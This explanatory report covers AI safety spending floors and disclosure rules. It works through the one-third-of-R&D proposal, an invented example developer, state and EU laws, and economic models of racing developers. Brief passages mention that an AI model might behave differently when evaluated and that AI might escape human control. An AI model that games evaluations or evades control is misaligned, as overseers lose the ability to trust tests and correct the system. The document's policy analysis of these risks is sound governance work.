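# Mandatory disclosure of AI safety resources and minimum safety spending

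## What a spending floor and a disclosure rule would regulate

Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind spend billions of dollars a year on developing artificial intelligence. Some of that money pays for work on keeping their systems from causing harm, and developers have mostly decided for themselves how much to spend on it. Two kinds of law could change this. A spending floor would require a developer to put at least a stated amount, or a stated fraction of its budget, into safety, while a disclosure rule would only require it to report what it puts in. The figure in circulation for a floor since 2023 is one-third, which *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2024) urged technology companies and public funders to adopt.

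### Safety resources and the safety share

An AI developer needs computing power ("compute"), which it gets from specialised chips that it rents or owns. In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, the economist Gan (2026) divides the use of compute into three categories. Some chips run models that answer customers' questions or write their code. Others are used to train stronger models and test better methods. The rest are used for research that makes models less likely to do harm. A chip used for one of these purposes is unavailable for the other two.

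AI R&D is a developer's research and development work on AI, including the computing power it uses but not the work of serving customers. Capabilities work is the part of AI R&D meant to make systems more capable rather than safer. Safety resources are the money, staff time and computing power a developer devotes to making its AI systems safe.

Developers could still disagree about what that last definition covers. The research areas that Bengio and colleagues want funded include methods for overseeing models that produce false but convincing answers, tools for understanding a model's inner workings, tests for dangerous abilities, and defences against people who misuse AI. They also include work on bias and on reflecting the values of different populations. A developer that counts everything on this list will report a larger figure than one that counts only research on losing control of AI,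 even if both do the same work.

The boundary between safety and capabilities work is no clearer. Gan separates the two by purpose. Dean and Larsen (2026) separate them by effect in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, a plan for auditing how AI companies use their chips. They count anything that improves capabilities as capabilities work, even if it also improves safety. In *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think a perfect sorting is impossible and would rather count some safety work as capabilities work than the reverse. They point out that counting everything an AI company does as capabilities work would be simple and impossible to game. But no company would then have any safety resources, so a rule about safety spending has to accept a looser definition.

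The safety share puts the two quantities together:

safety share = S / R

Here S stands for safety resources and R for total AI R&D resources, both in the same unit. The denominator matters because many published proposals divide by all of a developer's computing power, including the part that serves customers. Gan's model starts from a developer that gives 50 percent of its computing power to capabilities, 5 percent to safety and 45 percent to customers. Its safety share, S/R, is 5/55, or about 9 percent. One regulatory proposal in *How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, would reserve 70 percent of computing power for customers and 25 percent for safety research, leaving 5 percent for capabilities. The safety share would then be 25/30, or about 83 percent, so this proposal's "25 percent" floor is far more demanding than a floor of one-third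 of AI R&D.

The unit matters as well. Take an invented developer, Company X, with an AI R&D budget of $9 billion. It spends $5.5 billion on computing power, $2.5 billion on the pay of 2,000 research staff, and $1 billion on data and everything else. Its safety teams have 300 people, who cost $375 million. They use $220 million worth of computing power, and the company pays $35 million for outside testing. Company X then has three different safety shares:

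| Unit | Safety resources (S) | All AI R&D (R) | Safety share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | $630 million | $9 billion | 7% |
| Staff time | 300 people | 2,000 people | 15% |
| Computing power | $220 million worth | $5.5 billion worth | 4% |

None of the three is wrong. Safety teams at this company use many people and relatively few chips, which is probably realistic. According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, Anthropic cautioned, when giving its own figures, that safety research usually needs far less computing power than training a frontier model (one of the most advanced of its time), so a share of computing power does not show the whole safety effort. Yet computing power is also the unit that outsiders can most easily check. In *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Wheatley (2026) quotes Anthropic calling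 it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Money can measure all three kinds of resource, but only after someone decides how to price the chips a company owns and how to divide the salary of an engineer who does both safety and other work.

### Three legal instruments

Under a disclosure rule, Company X only has to report that it spent $630 million of its $9 billion on safety. It would also comply if it had spent $90 million and reported that. It would break the rule only by failing to report or by giving a false figure. The report may go to the public or only to a regulator.

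Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposes that companies regularly report how they use computing power and that third-party auditors check the reports. Lifland would like the reports to be public but does not consider publication essential. In a sample report drawn up by Dean and Larsen, 64 percent of computing power goes to capabilities R&D, 4 percent to other R&D, 4 percent to programs that screen customers' requests for misuse, and 21 percent to customers, while 7 percent sits idle. The safety share depends on what counts as safety work. If all the other R&D counts, safety makes up 4/68 of R&D, or 6 percent. If screening is added to both the safety figure and the total, the share is 8/72, or 11 percent. A disclosure rule therefore has to define its categories, or two companies' figures will not be comparable.

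The purpose of a disclosure rule depends on who is supposed to react to it. *Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003), an analysis of how governments regulate food, chemicals and pollution, distinguishes two purposes. A law may require disclosure because the public ought to have the information, or because gathering the figures may lead managers to pay attention to them and behave differently. For Company X, the second purpose would mean that a board member sees the 7 percent and asks about it. Whether boards do so is an empirical question. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* supports state laws that make companies describe their safety practices publicly, but argues that transparency alone is no longer enough.

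An adequacy duty goes further by requiring that resources be "appropriate" or "adequate" to the risk, without setting an amount. Company X would have to be able to defend its $630 million as enough for the systems it builds. The duty can tighten without any change in the law. If the company's next model is good at breaking into computer networks, a sum that was adequate last year may no longer be. A small developer of harmless systems could satisfy the same duty with very little. The drawback of this flexibility is that nobody knows in advance how much spending is enough. A regulator who thinks $630 million is too low has to show why to a company that understands its own systems much better.

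A spending floor removes that argument by setting the amount. If the floor were one-third of AI R&D spending, Company X would have to spend $3 billion on safety and would be $2.37 billion short. The requirement would be the same whether the company's risks were large or small.

Company X could make S one-third of R in several ways, with quite different effects. It could move $2.37 billion from capabilities work to safety and keep its total budget at $9 billion. It could leave capabilities work alone and add nearly $3.6 billion in new safety money, for a total budget of about $12.6 billion. This takes more safety money because each new dollar also increases R. Or it could spend nothing more on safety and cut capabilities work from $8.37 billion to $1.26 billion. This last option would disappoint a legislature that wants more safety research, but one that mainly wants AI to advance more slowly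 might prefer it.

If the floor were set in dollars instead of as a fraction, Company X could not comply by cutting its other AI R&D, because it would still have to spend $3 billion on safety. But in an industry that grows this fast, a fixed dollar amount would soon become a smaller share of the budget. If the company's AI R&D budget doubled to $18 billion, $3 billion would be only one-sixth of it. A floor can also be designed to rise. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5 percent of all computing power, which is low enough to be tolerable even if companies in effect used all of it for capabilities. It would then raise the floor towards 25 percent once the arrangement seemed to be producing safety research.

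A regulator cannot enforce a spending floor without receiving figures, so a floor includes a disclosure rule, at least towards the regulator. An adequacy duty does not necessarily include one, because a company might satisfy it with a paragraph asserting that its resources are appropriate, without giving anyone a figure.

### Inputs, processes and outcomes

All of these rules concern inputs, meaning what a developer spends. Most safety regulation instead covers processes or outcomes. A process rule governs what a company does. It might require Company X to test each model for the ability to help someone build a biological weapon, and to write down beforehand what it will do if the model has that ability. An outcome rule governs how safe the result must be, for instance by capping the probability of a catastrophe.

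Coglianese and Lazer classify rules by the stage of a firm's activity at which they intervene. Process rules either prescribe particular equipment or steps, or require the firm to analyse its own hazards and write its own plan for controlling them, which Coglianese and Lazer call management-based regulation. Outcome rules set a result and leave the method to the firm. A spending floor intervenes before all of these, fixing the quantity of resources but not the plan, the steps or the result.

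Safety spending is only a means to safety, and a company can spend $3 billion badly. The case for regulating it begins with the difficulty of observing outcomes. American meat inspection had a similar problem. Federal inspectors used to judge carcasses by sight and smell, which misses bacteria. In 1996 the Department of Agriculture began requiring meat and poultry plants to identify the hazards at every stage of production, choose points at which to control them, set a limit for each point, and keep records. Coglianese and Lazer conclude that such rules work relatively well where firms differ from one another and regulators have trouble measuring results.

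Measuring results is harder still for AI. A meat inspector can at least take a sample to a laboratory. Bengio and colleagues observe that tests of an AI model can show that it has a dangerous ability but cannot reliably show that it lacks one, because the ability may appear in a slightly different setting or after further training. A model might also behave differently when it is being evaluated. Regulators can count car accidents after they happen, but the AI Futures Project argues that assessment after the fact fails when a single failure would be irreversible.

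The other argument for a spending floor is competition. Coglianese and Lazer start from the standard economic point that private firms produce too little of what benefits society, because they bear the cost while others enjoy much of the gain. If Company X moves $2.37 billion into safety, its capabilities budget falls by 28 percent. A rival that does not follow gains ground on Company X, yet benefits as much as anyone if the money prevents a disaster. Bengio and colleagues describe the resulting choice for developers as one between building unsafe systems and falling behind competitors who accept more risk. A floor that binds every competitor removes most of the competitive disadvantage of being careful, though it does nothing about competitors in countries without one.

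These arguments are good, but they don't support spending floors in particular. Competition is a reason to regulate AI developers in some way, and would justify a testing requirement equally well. The difficulty of observing outcomes is a reason to avoid outcome rules, but meat inspectors responded to it with a process rule. The specific advantage of an input rule is that regulators can count dollars and chips. They can apply the same arithmetic to every company without judging whether its plan is good.

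The AI Futures Project takes this advantage seriously but still considers its own computing-power floors second best. Its ideal is an outcome rule, under which outside assessors would estimate the danger from each company's operations and the government would cap it, perhaps at a 1 percent chance of existential catastrophe per month. (It notes that the accepted chance of a catastrophic failure in aviation is one in a billion per flight-hour.) Unlike a spending floor, such a cap would reward a company for withdrawing a model that had started to misbehave or for choosing a safer but less efficient design. But risk estimates involve judgement, so companies would press the assessors for favourable ones, and a government could use them against a company it disliked. Computing-power floors are less open to that abuse.

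Counting safety spending helps only if the regulator counts the right things. Much of what a developer spends serves both safety and capabilities, and a spending floor gives companies an incentive to relabel existing work as safety work.

### The laws and institutions involved

In Europe, the main actor is the EU AI Office, a part of the European Commission that oversees providers of general-purpose AI models under the EU's AI Act. Developers can voluntarily follow its code of practice to show that they comply with the act.

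The United States has no equivalent federal law, but three states have acted. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a frontier AI framework, a document describing how they manage catastrophic risk. New York's RAISE Act, signed that December, imposes similar duties. Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, which also requires outside evaluation. California and New York require developers only to disclose whether they used outside evaluators, according to *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of frontier AI rules by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington research institute. CSIS found four duties recurring in the American and European texts: to adopt a safety framework, to publish it, to assess risks and to reduce them. These duties concern process, so any provisions on resources would be in the details of the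 laws.

Outside evaluators are organisations that test a developer's models or examine its practices without belonging to it. An embedded evaluator works inside the company, with access comparable to its staff's. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* announces a plan to host several embedded evaluators, who would monitor, among other things, how the company divides its computing power.

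Three questions about Company X remain open. The first is why it should have to spend $3 billion on safety rather than $1 billion or $5 billion. The second is whether any law in the EU, California, New York or Illinois requires it to spend that much, or even to disclose the $630 million figure for its current spending. The third is how an auditor could verify that figure if the company disclosed it.

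## The call for one-third of AI R&D: expert statements and surveys

The $3 billion target for Company X goes back to two documents that AI researchers published in the last week of October 2023, just before Britain hosted an international summit on AI safety. A revised version of one followed in 2024. None of the three texts proposes a law, and they differ on who should pay and what the money is for.

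### The wording of the three texts

On 24 October 2023, *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (Bengio, Hinton and colleagues, 2023) called on major technology companies and public funders to put at least one-third of their AI R&D budgets into safety and ethical use. Its 24 authors included a Nobel laureate and three winners of the Turing Award, the highest prize in computer science (Insurance Journal, 2023). *Science* published the revised version in May 2024.

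The IDAIS-Oxford statement came a week after the first paper. It was produced by the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between scientists from China, the West and elsewhere. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at the University of California, Berkeley, a partner in the meeting, gives the text in English and Chinese in *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023). The statement's 19 signatories asked leading AI developers for a "minimum spending commitment" of one-third of their AI R&D. They included Andrew Yao and Ya-Qin Zhang of Tsinghua University and Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, so prominent Chinese scientists have backed the figure from the start. But six of the 19 had also written the first paper, so the two documents are closer to one endorsement than to two independent ones.

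The paper and the IDAIS statement call for spending by different groups of companies. Both versions of the paper refer to "major tech companies", which would include a retailer or social network with a large AI budget, even if most of that budget went to recommending products or ranking posts. The IDAIS statement refers to "leading AI developers", which better describes a company like Anthropic.

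The calls apply to government funding as well as company spending, which news reports of a demand on AI companies can obscure. Under the paper's wording, a national science agency, like a company, would put at least a third of its AI budget into safety. The IDAIS signatories wanted government agencies to fund academic and non-profit research on safety and governance "in at least the same proportion", presumably of public AI R&D, though they did not specify this. A minimum spending requirement for developers would therefore meet only part of either request.

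The 2023 paper names five research problems but calls for a third of the budget to go to "safety and ethical use" in general. The *Science* version lists nine problems and explicitly ties the money to them. The additions include methods for judging whether a model is inclined to use its dangerous abilities, ways of estimating risk to society as a whole, and defences against AI-enabled attacks. The IDAIS statement omits both the list of problems and the reference to ethical use. Its signatories wanted AI systems that follow their designers' intentions and suitable norms, withstand attackers and rare failures, and stay under human control. The Chinese text of the statement is narrower still, calling for funding for safety *research*, while the English refers only to "AI safety".

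Suppose that Company X has one team that checks its models for racial bias in hiring and another that blocks customers' requests for help with weapons. The bias team's budget counts towards the third under the *Science* wording but may not under the IDAIS wording. The blocking team's work is safety work under the English text, but much of it is not research, so the Chinese text may exclude it. A legislature would have to settle such cases, although an open appeal did not need to.

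All three texts request the spending rather than propose to mandate it, which seems deliberate. Bengio and colleagues wanted regulators to require model registration, incident reporting and whistleblower protection, but only called on companies to spend one-third of their AI R&D budgets on safety. CHAI's document likewise calls for mandatory registration and independent audits, but only a "commitment" on spending. None of the texts asks developers to report what they spend on safety, so outsiders could not have checked whether a company that promised one-third in November 2023 was keeping its promise.

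### "Comparable to their funding for AI capabilities"

Both versions of the paper describe the one-third as "comparable to their funding for AI capabilities". This is not literally true, because a developer that spends one-third of its AI R&D budget on safety spends twice as much on everything else. With a $9 billion budget, Company X would spend $3 billion on safety and $6 billion on other work. Equal funding would require $4.5 billion for each, a safety share of one-half.

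The phrase could make sense if AI R&D had a third component, neither safety nor capabilities, such as adapting finished models for particular products, and each of the three got a third of the budget. In the sample report by Dean and Larsen, however, "other R&D" uses only 4 percent of computing power, compared with 64 percent for capabilities.

The paper probably uses "comparable" loosely, to mean an amount of the same general size, such as half as much rather than a twentieth. It may instead be setting one-third as the minimum and parity as the goal, since it asks for "at least" a third. Either reading is fine for an appeal, but if one legislature required one-third and another required parity, their minimums for Company X would differ by $1.5 billion.

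### Where the number came from

None of the three texts contains a calculation of the one-third figure. The *Science* version cites one source for the request, a 2021 catalogue of unsolved problems in machine-learning safety, which supports the list of things to fund but not the amount.

The call for "comparable" safety funding came before the call for one-third. In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google and five months before the first paper, Hinton wrote on Twitter that AI development should continue but that developers should "put comparable resources into making sure it's safe" (Fortune, 2023). OpenAI had also named a specific share before that paper, pledging a fifth of its computing power to one safety project. It seems plausible that one-third began as a way to make "comparable" concrete, but this is a guess based on the order of events.

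The authors do make a case for spending more. They argue that bigger models alone will not solve many of the safety problems, that researchers have done comparatively little work on them, and that being unprepared would be far worse than preparing too early. If they are right, a developer spending 5 percent on safety should spend more. But the same reasoning would support going from 5 to 10 percent, or from 33 to 50, unless the benefit of extra spending falls quickly enough at some point. The texts don't discuss how quickly it falls, which the economic models are meant to estimate.

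The *Science* version contains one number that looks like evidence for the one-third, an estimate that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications are about safety. Bengio and colleagues added this estimate after they had made the request, to show how lopsided the field was, so it cannot have been the basis for the request. In the 2023 paper, they wrote only that "far less" went into safety than into making systems more powerful.

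The two figures don't show that safety funding needs to grow at least elevenfold, because the 1 to 3 percent is a share of papers, not money. A paper that took two people a summer counts as much as one that used millions of dollars' worth of chips. The papers also come from universities and companies everywhere, whereas the request concerns the budgets of big companies and public funders. A developer can do a great deal of safety or capabilities work without publishing any of it. Company X's safety share is 7 percent by spending, but it could be 1 percent or 40 percent by published papers. The estimate is also becoming outdated, since it relies on a 2022 study and an online almanac accessed in February 2024.

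### Later numbers

The best-known restatements come from Hinton, who referred to computing power instead of budgets. In the June 2024 interview *'50-50 chance' that AI outsmarts humanity, Geoffrey Hinton says* (BNN Bloomberg), he recommended that companies use 20 to 30 percent of their computing resources to study how AI might escape human control. In *"Godfather of AI" Geoffrey Hinton warns AI could take control from humans* (CBS News, 2025), he put the figure at "like a third" of computing power. CBS News asked the AI companies concerned what fraction they used for safety research, and none gave a number.

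Hinton's 20 percent may be more demanding than the one-third called for in *Science*. If he meant 20 percent of all of a company's computing power, that total includes the chips that serve customers. In Gan's reference case, serving customers takes 45 percent of the total, which leaves 55 percent for R&D. Safety research that used 20 percent of the total would then take 20/55, or 36 percent, of R&D computing power. At 30 percent of the total it would take 55 percent of R&D computing power, and at one-third, 61 percent. Hinton's purpose was also narrower, since work on bias would count towards the one-third in *Science* but would hardly count as research on how AI might evade control.

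Two proposals from 2026 use the figure of 25 percent. AI Futures Project gives it as an example for its rising floor, in a set of "tentative proposals" that took its staff most of a week. The other proposal is *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points* (ptd, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong. Developers would have to reach 25 percent by the time models score 205 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), and go higher as models improve further. The index combines a model's results on many tests into one score.

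This forum post is unusual in explaining how it derived its numbers. According to ptd, safety takes at least 20 to 30 percent of the capital cost of many nuclear plants, and 25 percent is the midpoint. The trigger score of 205 comes from comparing the Chernobyl accident, which did about $700 billion of damage, with the most damaging AI attack so far, which did perhaps $3 billion to $6 billion at a time when the strongest public model scored 169. If danger doubles with every 5 points, a rise of 35 points doubles it seven times, multiplying it by 128, which is enough to get from $5.5 billion to $700 billion. Adding 35 points to 169 gives 204.

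The author concedes that the doubling assumption is heavily simplified and inaccurate. The nuclear analogy is also flawed. A nuclear plant's safety costs are largely for containment buildings and backup cooling, which engineers know how to build and regulators know how to specify, and the percentage is calculated from those costs. AI developers have no comparable list of safety measures, so their 25 percent would fund research that may not succeed. Still, readers can identify and dispute the weak step in this derivation, which they can't do with the one-third figure.

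The table puts the proposals on one scale. For Hinton's and ptd's figures, this means assuming that they refer to all computing power and that customers use 45 percent of it, as in Gan's case. The AI Futures Project gives its own figure for the customer share, 70 percent.

| Proposal | Stated amount | Safety share of AI R&D | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bengio and colleagues, 2023 and 2024 | at least one-third of AI R&D budget | 33% or more | request |
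| IDAIS-Oxford statement, in CHAI, 2023 | at least one-third of AI R&D | 33% or more | voluntary commitment |
| Hinton in BNN Bloomberg, 2024 | 20–30% of computing power | 36–55% | recommendation |
| Hinton in CBS News, 2025 | about a third of computing power | 61% | recommendation |
| AI Futures Project, 2026 | up to 25% of computing power | 83% | legal minimum |
| ptd, 2026 | 25% of computing power, then more | 45% | commitment, or government pressure |

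The stated amounts cluster between 20 and 33 percent, but they do not show a consensus, because the safety shares range from 33 to 83 percent.

### From request to law

Hinton has come closer than the 2023 texts to asking for a legal requirement. In the BNN Bloomberg interview, he had little faith that individual companies would choose safety over profit, but thought they might accept a rule that bound them all: "It would be equally difficult for all of them." This is the competition argument for a spending minimum, and it does not depend on the one-third figure.

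Legislators do not seem to have taken up the idea, and no prominent bill appears to contain a safety percentage. In September 2026, US senators were discussing a "duty of care". According to Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026), they were debating whether the commerce secretary should be able to demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Company X might offer its $630 million as part of that proof, but no amount would satisfy the duty if the steps themselves were unreasonable.

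Campaigners have also asked for other measures. In a letter to the Senate that month, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) and a coalition of other organisations requested binding safety standards set by the government and compulsory independent audits, but did not mention a spending share. Two of the signatories have links to the IDAIS-Oxford statement. FAR.AI was a partner in the meeting, and the president of the Future of Life Institute signed the statement. Hinton's emphasis has also shifted. In an interview the following month, which Huxiu's *Hinton最新访谈* (2026) summarises, he argued for an approval system like the one for new medicines, with developers having to prove that a model is safe before releasing it. In October, Hinton, Bengio and some 400 other scientists signed a letter calling for an international regulator and for companies to make AI breaches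 public (Nichols, 2026, *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists calling for international AI regulator*).

These people may still support the one-third figure. But if a regulator can demand proof of safety, how much the developer spends on producing it matters much less, and the developer can decide the amount itself.

### Objections to a fixed fraction

Critics can object that the one-third figure is arbitrary, since Bengio and colleagues could have written "a quarter" or "half" without changing the rest of their paper. Defenders can answer that every numerical rule is somewhat arbitrary. Nobody can show that a speed limit should be 50 kilometres an hour rather than 48, but drivers are still better off with a limit. If developers now spend a few percent on safety, then 25, 33 and 50 percent would all require a large increase.

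That answer works better for an appeal than for a law, because requiring Company X to spend a third instead of a quarter would cost it another $750 million a year, and someone should be able to explain what the extra money buys. A floor that rises with results, like the AI Futures Project's, makes the starting figure less important, though it requires a regulator who can recognise progress on safety.

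A fixed fraction also fits poorly with the rest of the *Science* paper, in which Bengio and colleagues call for rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capabilities and relax if progress slows. A one-third requirement would do neither. The Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank, has proposed a scheme closer to this conditional approach. The government would specify which kinds of automated AI research are likely to be dangerous and set thresholds for them. Only when a developer crossed a threshold would incentives push resources out of that research and into making it safer, or into spreading the benefits of existing models. The drawback is that someone has to measure risk well enough to set the thresholds, and the difficulty of doing so is what made an input rule attractive.

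Another objection is that money is not what safety research lacks. If the hard problems need a new idea, doubling the budget may produce more papers without producing that idea. "Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress", published in *Science*, partly concedes this, saying that some problems may require leaps of progress and that it is unknown whether technical work can solve them in time. It replies that so few people have tried that more effort has a fair chance of helping. Much safety work is also limited by resources. AI Futures Project notes that some research programmes need large amounts of computing power for experiments in advance or for monitoring models while they run. Hinton wants many experiments on systems slightly less intelligent than people, while people can still control them, and such experiments have to use expensive models. The objection therefore applies much less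 to funding for experiments and monitoring than to funding for theory.

The shortage of qualified researchers is a more practical worry. To spend a third of staff time on safety without increasing its total headcount, Company X would need 667 people in safety instead of 300. If all its competitors had to make the same change in the same year, the companies would bid for the same few specialists, and part of the new money would go to higher salaries for people who already work on safety.

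But Company X employs 1,700 other researchers, many of whom could learn to do safety work. It could also spend more of the money on chips, since a third of its computing budget would be about $1.8 billion, eight times what its safety teams use now. Under the AI Futures Project's plan, it could donate computing power to non-profit safety groups outside the company. The public half of the one-third request would help train new researchers. Bengio and colleagues suggest that governments go beyond ordinary grants and offer prizes or make advance market commitments, which are promises to buy something that does not exist yet if someone makes it. All this takes years, so the shortage is a good reason to phase a floor in slowly but a weak reason to reject one.

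### What researchers say when asked

Open letters attract people who already agree with them, so a survey is a better test of opinion in the field. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace et al., 2024) reports the largest survey of AI researchers, conducted in autumn 2023, the same season as the one-third call. The survey went to people who had published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 replied, about 15 percent of those reached. About 70 percent of respondents said society should prioritise AI safety research "more" or "much more" than it did at the time, compared with about half in a similar survey in 2016.

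Researchers who ignored the invitation may care less about safety than those who replied, but that difference is unlikely to fully explain such a large majority. Most AI researchers probably did think that safety research deserved a higher priority. However, the question does not mention budgets or companies. A researcher who would raise the safety share from 2 percent to 4 percent gives the same answer as one who would raise it to a third, and neither has to say which capabilities work should be cut.

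Signatures don't show much more precisely how much spending experts support. Hinton endorsed "at least one-third" in October 2023 and again in May 2024, then recommended 20 to 30 percent a month later. The figures use different units, so he did not contradict himself, but the change suggests that even the best-known supporter isn't firmly committed to the exact figure. A survey that tested the one-third call would ask researchers to divide a budget like Company X's $9 billion.

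## Economic models of how much safety spending is enough

An economist would ask what the last dollar of Company X's $3 billion buys. The usual rule is that safety spending should rise until one more dollar reduces expected harm by only a dollar. Some models apply this rule to a whole society, while others predict what competing developers would spend without intervention.

### What a society should spend

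The Stanford economist Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, treats society as one average person who divides an income between consumption and reducing the risk that AI kills everyone. The person chooses spending x to maximise

u(c) + (1 − δ(x)) · β · V, where c + x = y

Here y is income, c is consumption, and u(c) is the satisfaction from that consumption. V is the value of the rest of the person's life, β is the discount applied to that future value, and δ(x) is the probability of extinction after spending x. The basic version gives no weight to future generations.

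Jones values a life at $10 million, as US agencies do when they write safety rules. That is about 180 times average yearly consumption of $56,000. The risk without any spending is 1 percent, falling at the end of a decade. Spending lowers it according to

δ(x) = (1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀e^(−αx)

where δ₀ is the starting risk, φ is the fraction of it that money can remove, and α is how well the money works. Jones sets φ at one-half, and sets α so that spending an entire year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. A second year's GDP would remove half of the remainder, so returns diminish.

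The best amount of spending satisfies u′(c) = −δ′(x) · β · V. The left side is what the person loses by consuming a little less, and the right side is the value of the extra safety. With these inputs, Jones calculates that society should spend 15.8 percent of GDP every year for ten years. Changing one assumption at a time gives results from 5.9 percent to 29.5 percent, and the highest is for a society that also values one future generation. The average across 10 million simulations with varied inputs is 8.1 percent, but the best amount is zero in a third of the simulations.

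If the starting risk is 0.5 percent, spending can remove up to half of it, or 0.25 percentage points. Jones lowers the value of life to $7.5 million because the person will be ten years older when the danger arrives. After discounting, that is about 122 years of consumption, so removing 0.25 points of risk is worth 0.0025 × 122, or 0.30 years of consumption. Jones's approximate formula subtracts 0.20 for the limited effectiveness of spending, which gives 10 percent of GDP. The exact solution is 8.3 percent of GDP, which would lower the risk from 0.50 to 0.39 percent.

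However, this spending appears to cost more than it is worth. Spending 8.3 percent of $56,000 each year for ten years costs about $46,000 per person. If a life is valued at $7.5 million, reducing the risk of death by 0.11 percentage points is worth only about $8,000. The discrepancy seems to come from a mismatch of units, because the formula compares the value of a life, measured in years of consumption, with one year of spending, although the spending lasts ten. Counting all ten years reduces optimal spending to zero, both here and in the 15.8 percent case.

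The published percentages are therefore probably much too high for the assumptions behind them, but those assumptions are cautious. Jones cites a survey in which AI researchers' median estimates of the risk were 5 or 10 percent, depending on the question. A starting risk of 5 percent is ten times the risk in the reworked case, which offsets the tenfold cost and brings the answer back to 8.3 percent.

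The effectiveness of the spending matters just as much. If the risk is again 1 percent and all ten years of cost are counted, but the first 1 percent of one year's GDP would remove a tenth of the removable risk because the cheapest and most useful research comes first, the best amount is about 1.7 percent of GDP a year instead of zero. Nobody has measured how much risk a marginal dollar removes, so both Jones and this example assume a value.

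Other economists also think society spends too little. Shulman and Thornley, in *Longtermism's Limited Role*, argue that ordinary cost-benefit analysis justifies much more government spending on preventing catastrophes, even without giving future generations special weight. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, calculate that society should be willing to give up at least 10 percent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. That figure assumes the spending would remove the risk with certainty, so it isn't a sensible budget for research that may fail.

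### Why a share of GDP is not a safety share

One percent of American GDP is roughly $290 billion a year, about 32 times Company X's entire AI R&D budget. Much of that money would have to fund work that no developer does, such as preparing hospitals for an engineered disease. Jones's model also has no companies in it, only an average person who both pays for safety and benefits from it, so it cannot be used to determine what share developers should pay.

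Applying the last-dollar rule directly to Company X doesn't settle how much it should spend either. Reaching one-third would cost it another $2.37 billion a year. At $10 million each, the lives of 340 million Americans are worth $3.4 quadrillion, so the extra money would pay for itself if it reduced the probability of losing them all by seven in ten million. Supporters and sceptics of the floor can easily disagree about whether it would have an effect that small, and no experiment could resolve the disagreement.

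### Why competing developers spend too little

Models of competition are more useful because they compare what developers choose with what would be better for all of them. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models n teams racing to build the first powerful AI. Each team picks a safety level s between 0 and 1. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team's payoff is 1 if it wins safely, 0 if there is a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival wins safely, where e measures how much the teams dislike losing to each other.

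Suppose no team knows how capable anyone is, itself included, and capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and μ. A team that cuts its safety level by a tiny amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning instead of losing is worth s · e. The price is an additional risk of ε if it wins, which happens with probability 1/n. Teams stop cutting when gain and price are equal:

s · e/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(e · n)

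If this comes to more than 1, they take full precautions. When μ and e both equal 1, two teams each choose s = 0.5, and the chance of disaster is 50 percent. With five teams, each chooses s = 0.2, and the chance rises to 80 percent. If e is only 0.5, two teams take full precautions, because neither minds losing much.

A common minimum makes both teams better off in this model. At the 50 percent risk, each team expects a payoff of 0.25, since it wins half the time and its AI works half the time. If a rule forced both to s = 0.8, each would still win half the time but would expect 0.40. Neither team would stay at 0.8 voluntarily, because by reducing its safety by a small amount ε it would gain 0.8ε and lose only 0.5ε. However, this rule sets how safe the AI must be, whereas a spending floor sets only how much a developer must spend.

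The temptation is worse because the harm is shared. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three companies that each add a third of the total danger. A company that speeds up endangers all three but considers only its own loss. It also improves its chance of winning the commercial prize, though the industry gains nothing when the prize changes hands. If only one company cuts its capabilities work to the level best for all three, the reduction in risk is 27 percent of what a common rule at that level would achieve, because the other two keep racing, though somewhat more slowly.

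Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) find in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* that adding companies to the race shifts resources from safety to speed. With enough competitors, companies race even when they expect the prize to do more harm than good. Dziuda explains, in an account by the Harris School of Public Policy (2026), that a catastrophe would hit a company whether or not it had joined the race, so it may as well try to win. This gives developers a selfish reason to ask for rules that apply to all of them.

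Companies might sometimes be cautious enough without a law. In the model in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two evenly matched companies can both choose to pause when their systems are only slightly more capable than safety research can handle. When the gap is larger, they race, and this can happen even if safety research is progressing quickly. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) shows that companies may release AI too early because they want a head start, but may also wait too long because they want to learn from their rivals' mistakes.

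In competition models, disclosure can raise or lower the risk of disaster. In Armstrong and colleagues' two-team example, letting the teams see each other's capabilities raises that risk from 50 to 67 percent, because they can see when the race is close. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, report the opposite from a later model, in which revealing capabilities lowers risk unless the race is fierce and cutting corners nearly guarantees victory. Rivals would learn something about Company X's capabilities if it had to publish its total computing power, but much less if it had to publish only the share it devotes to safety.

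### What a floor does to the race

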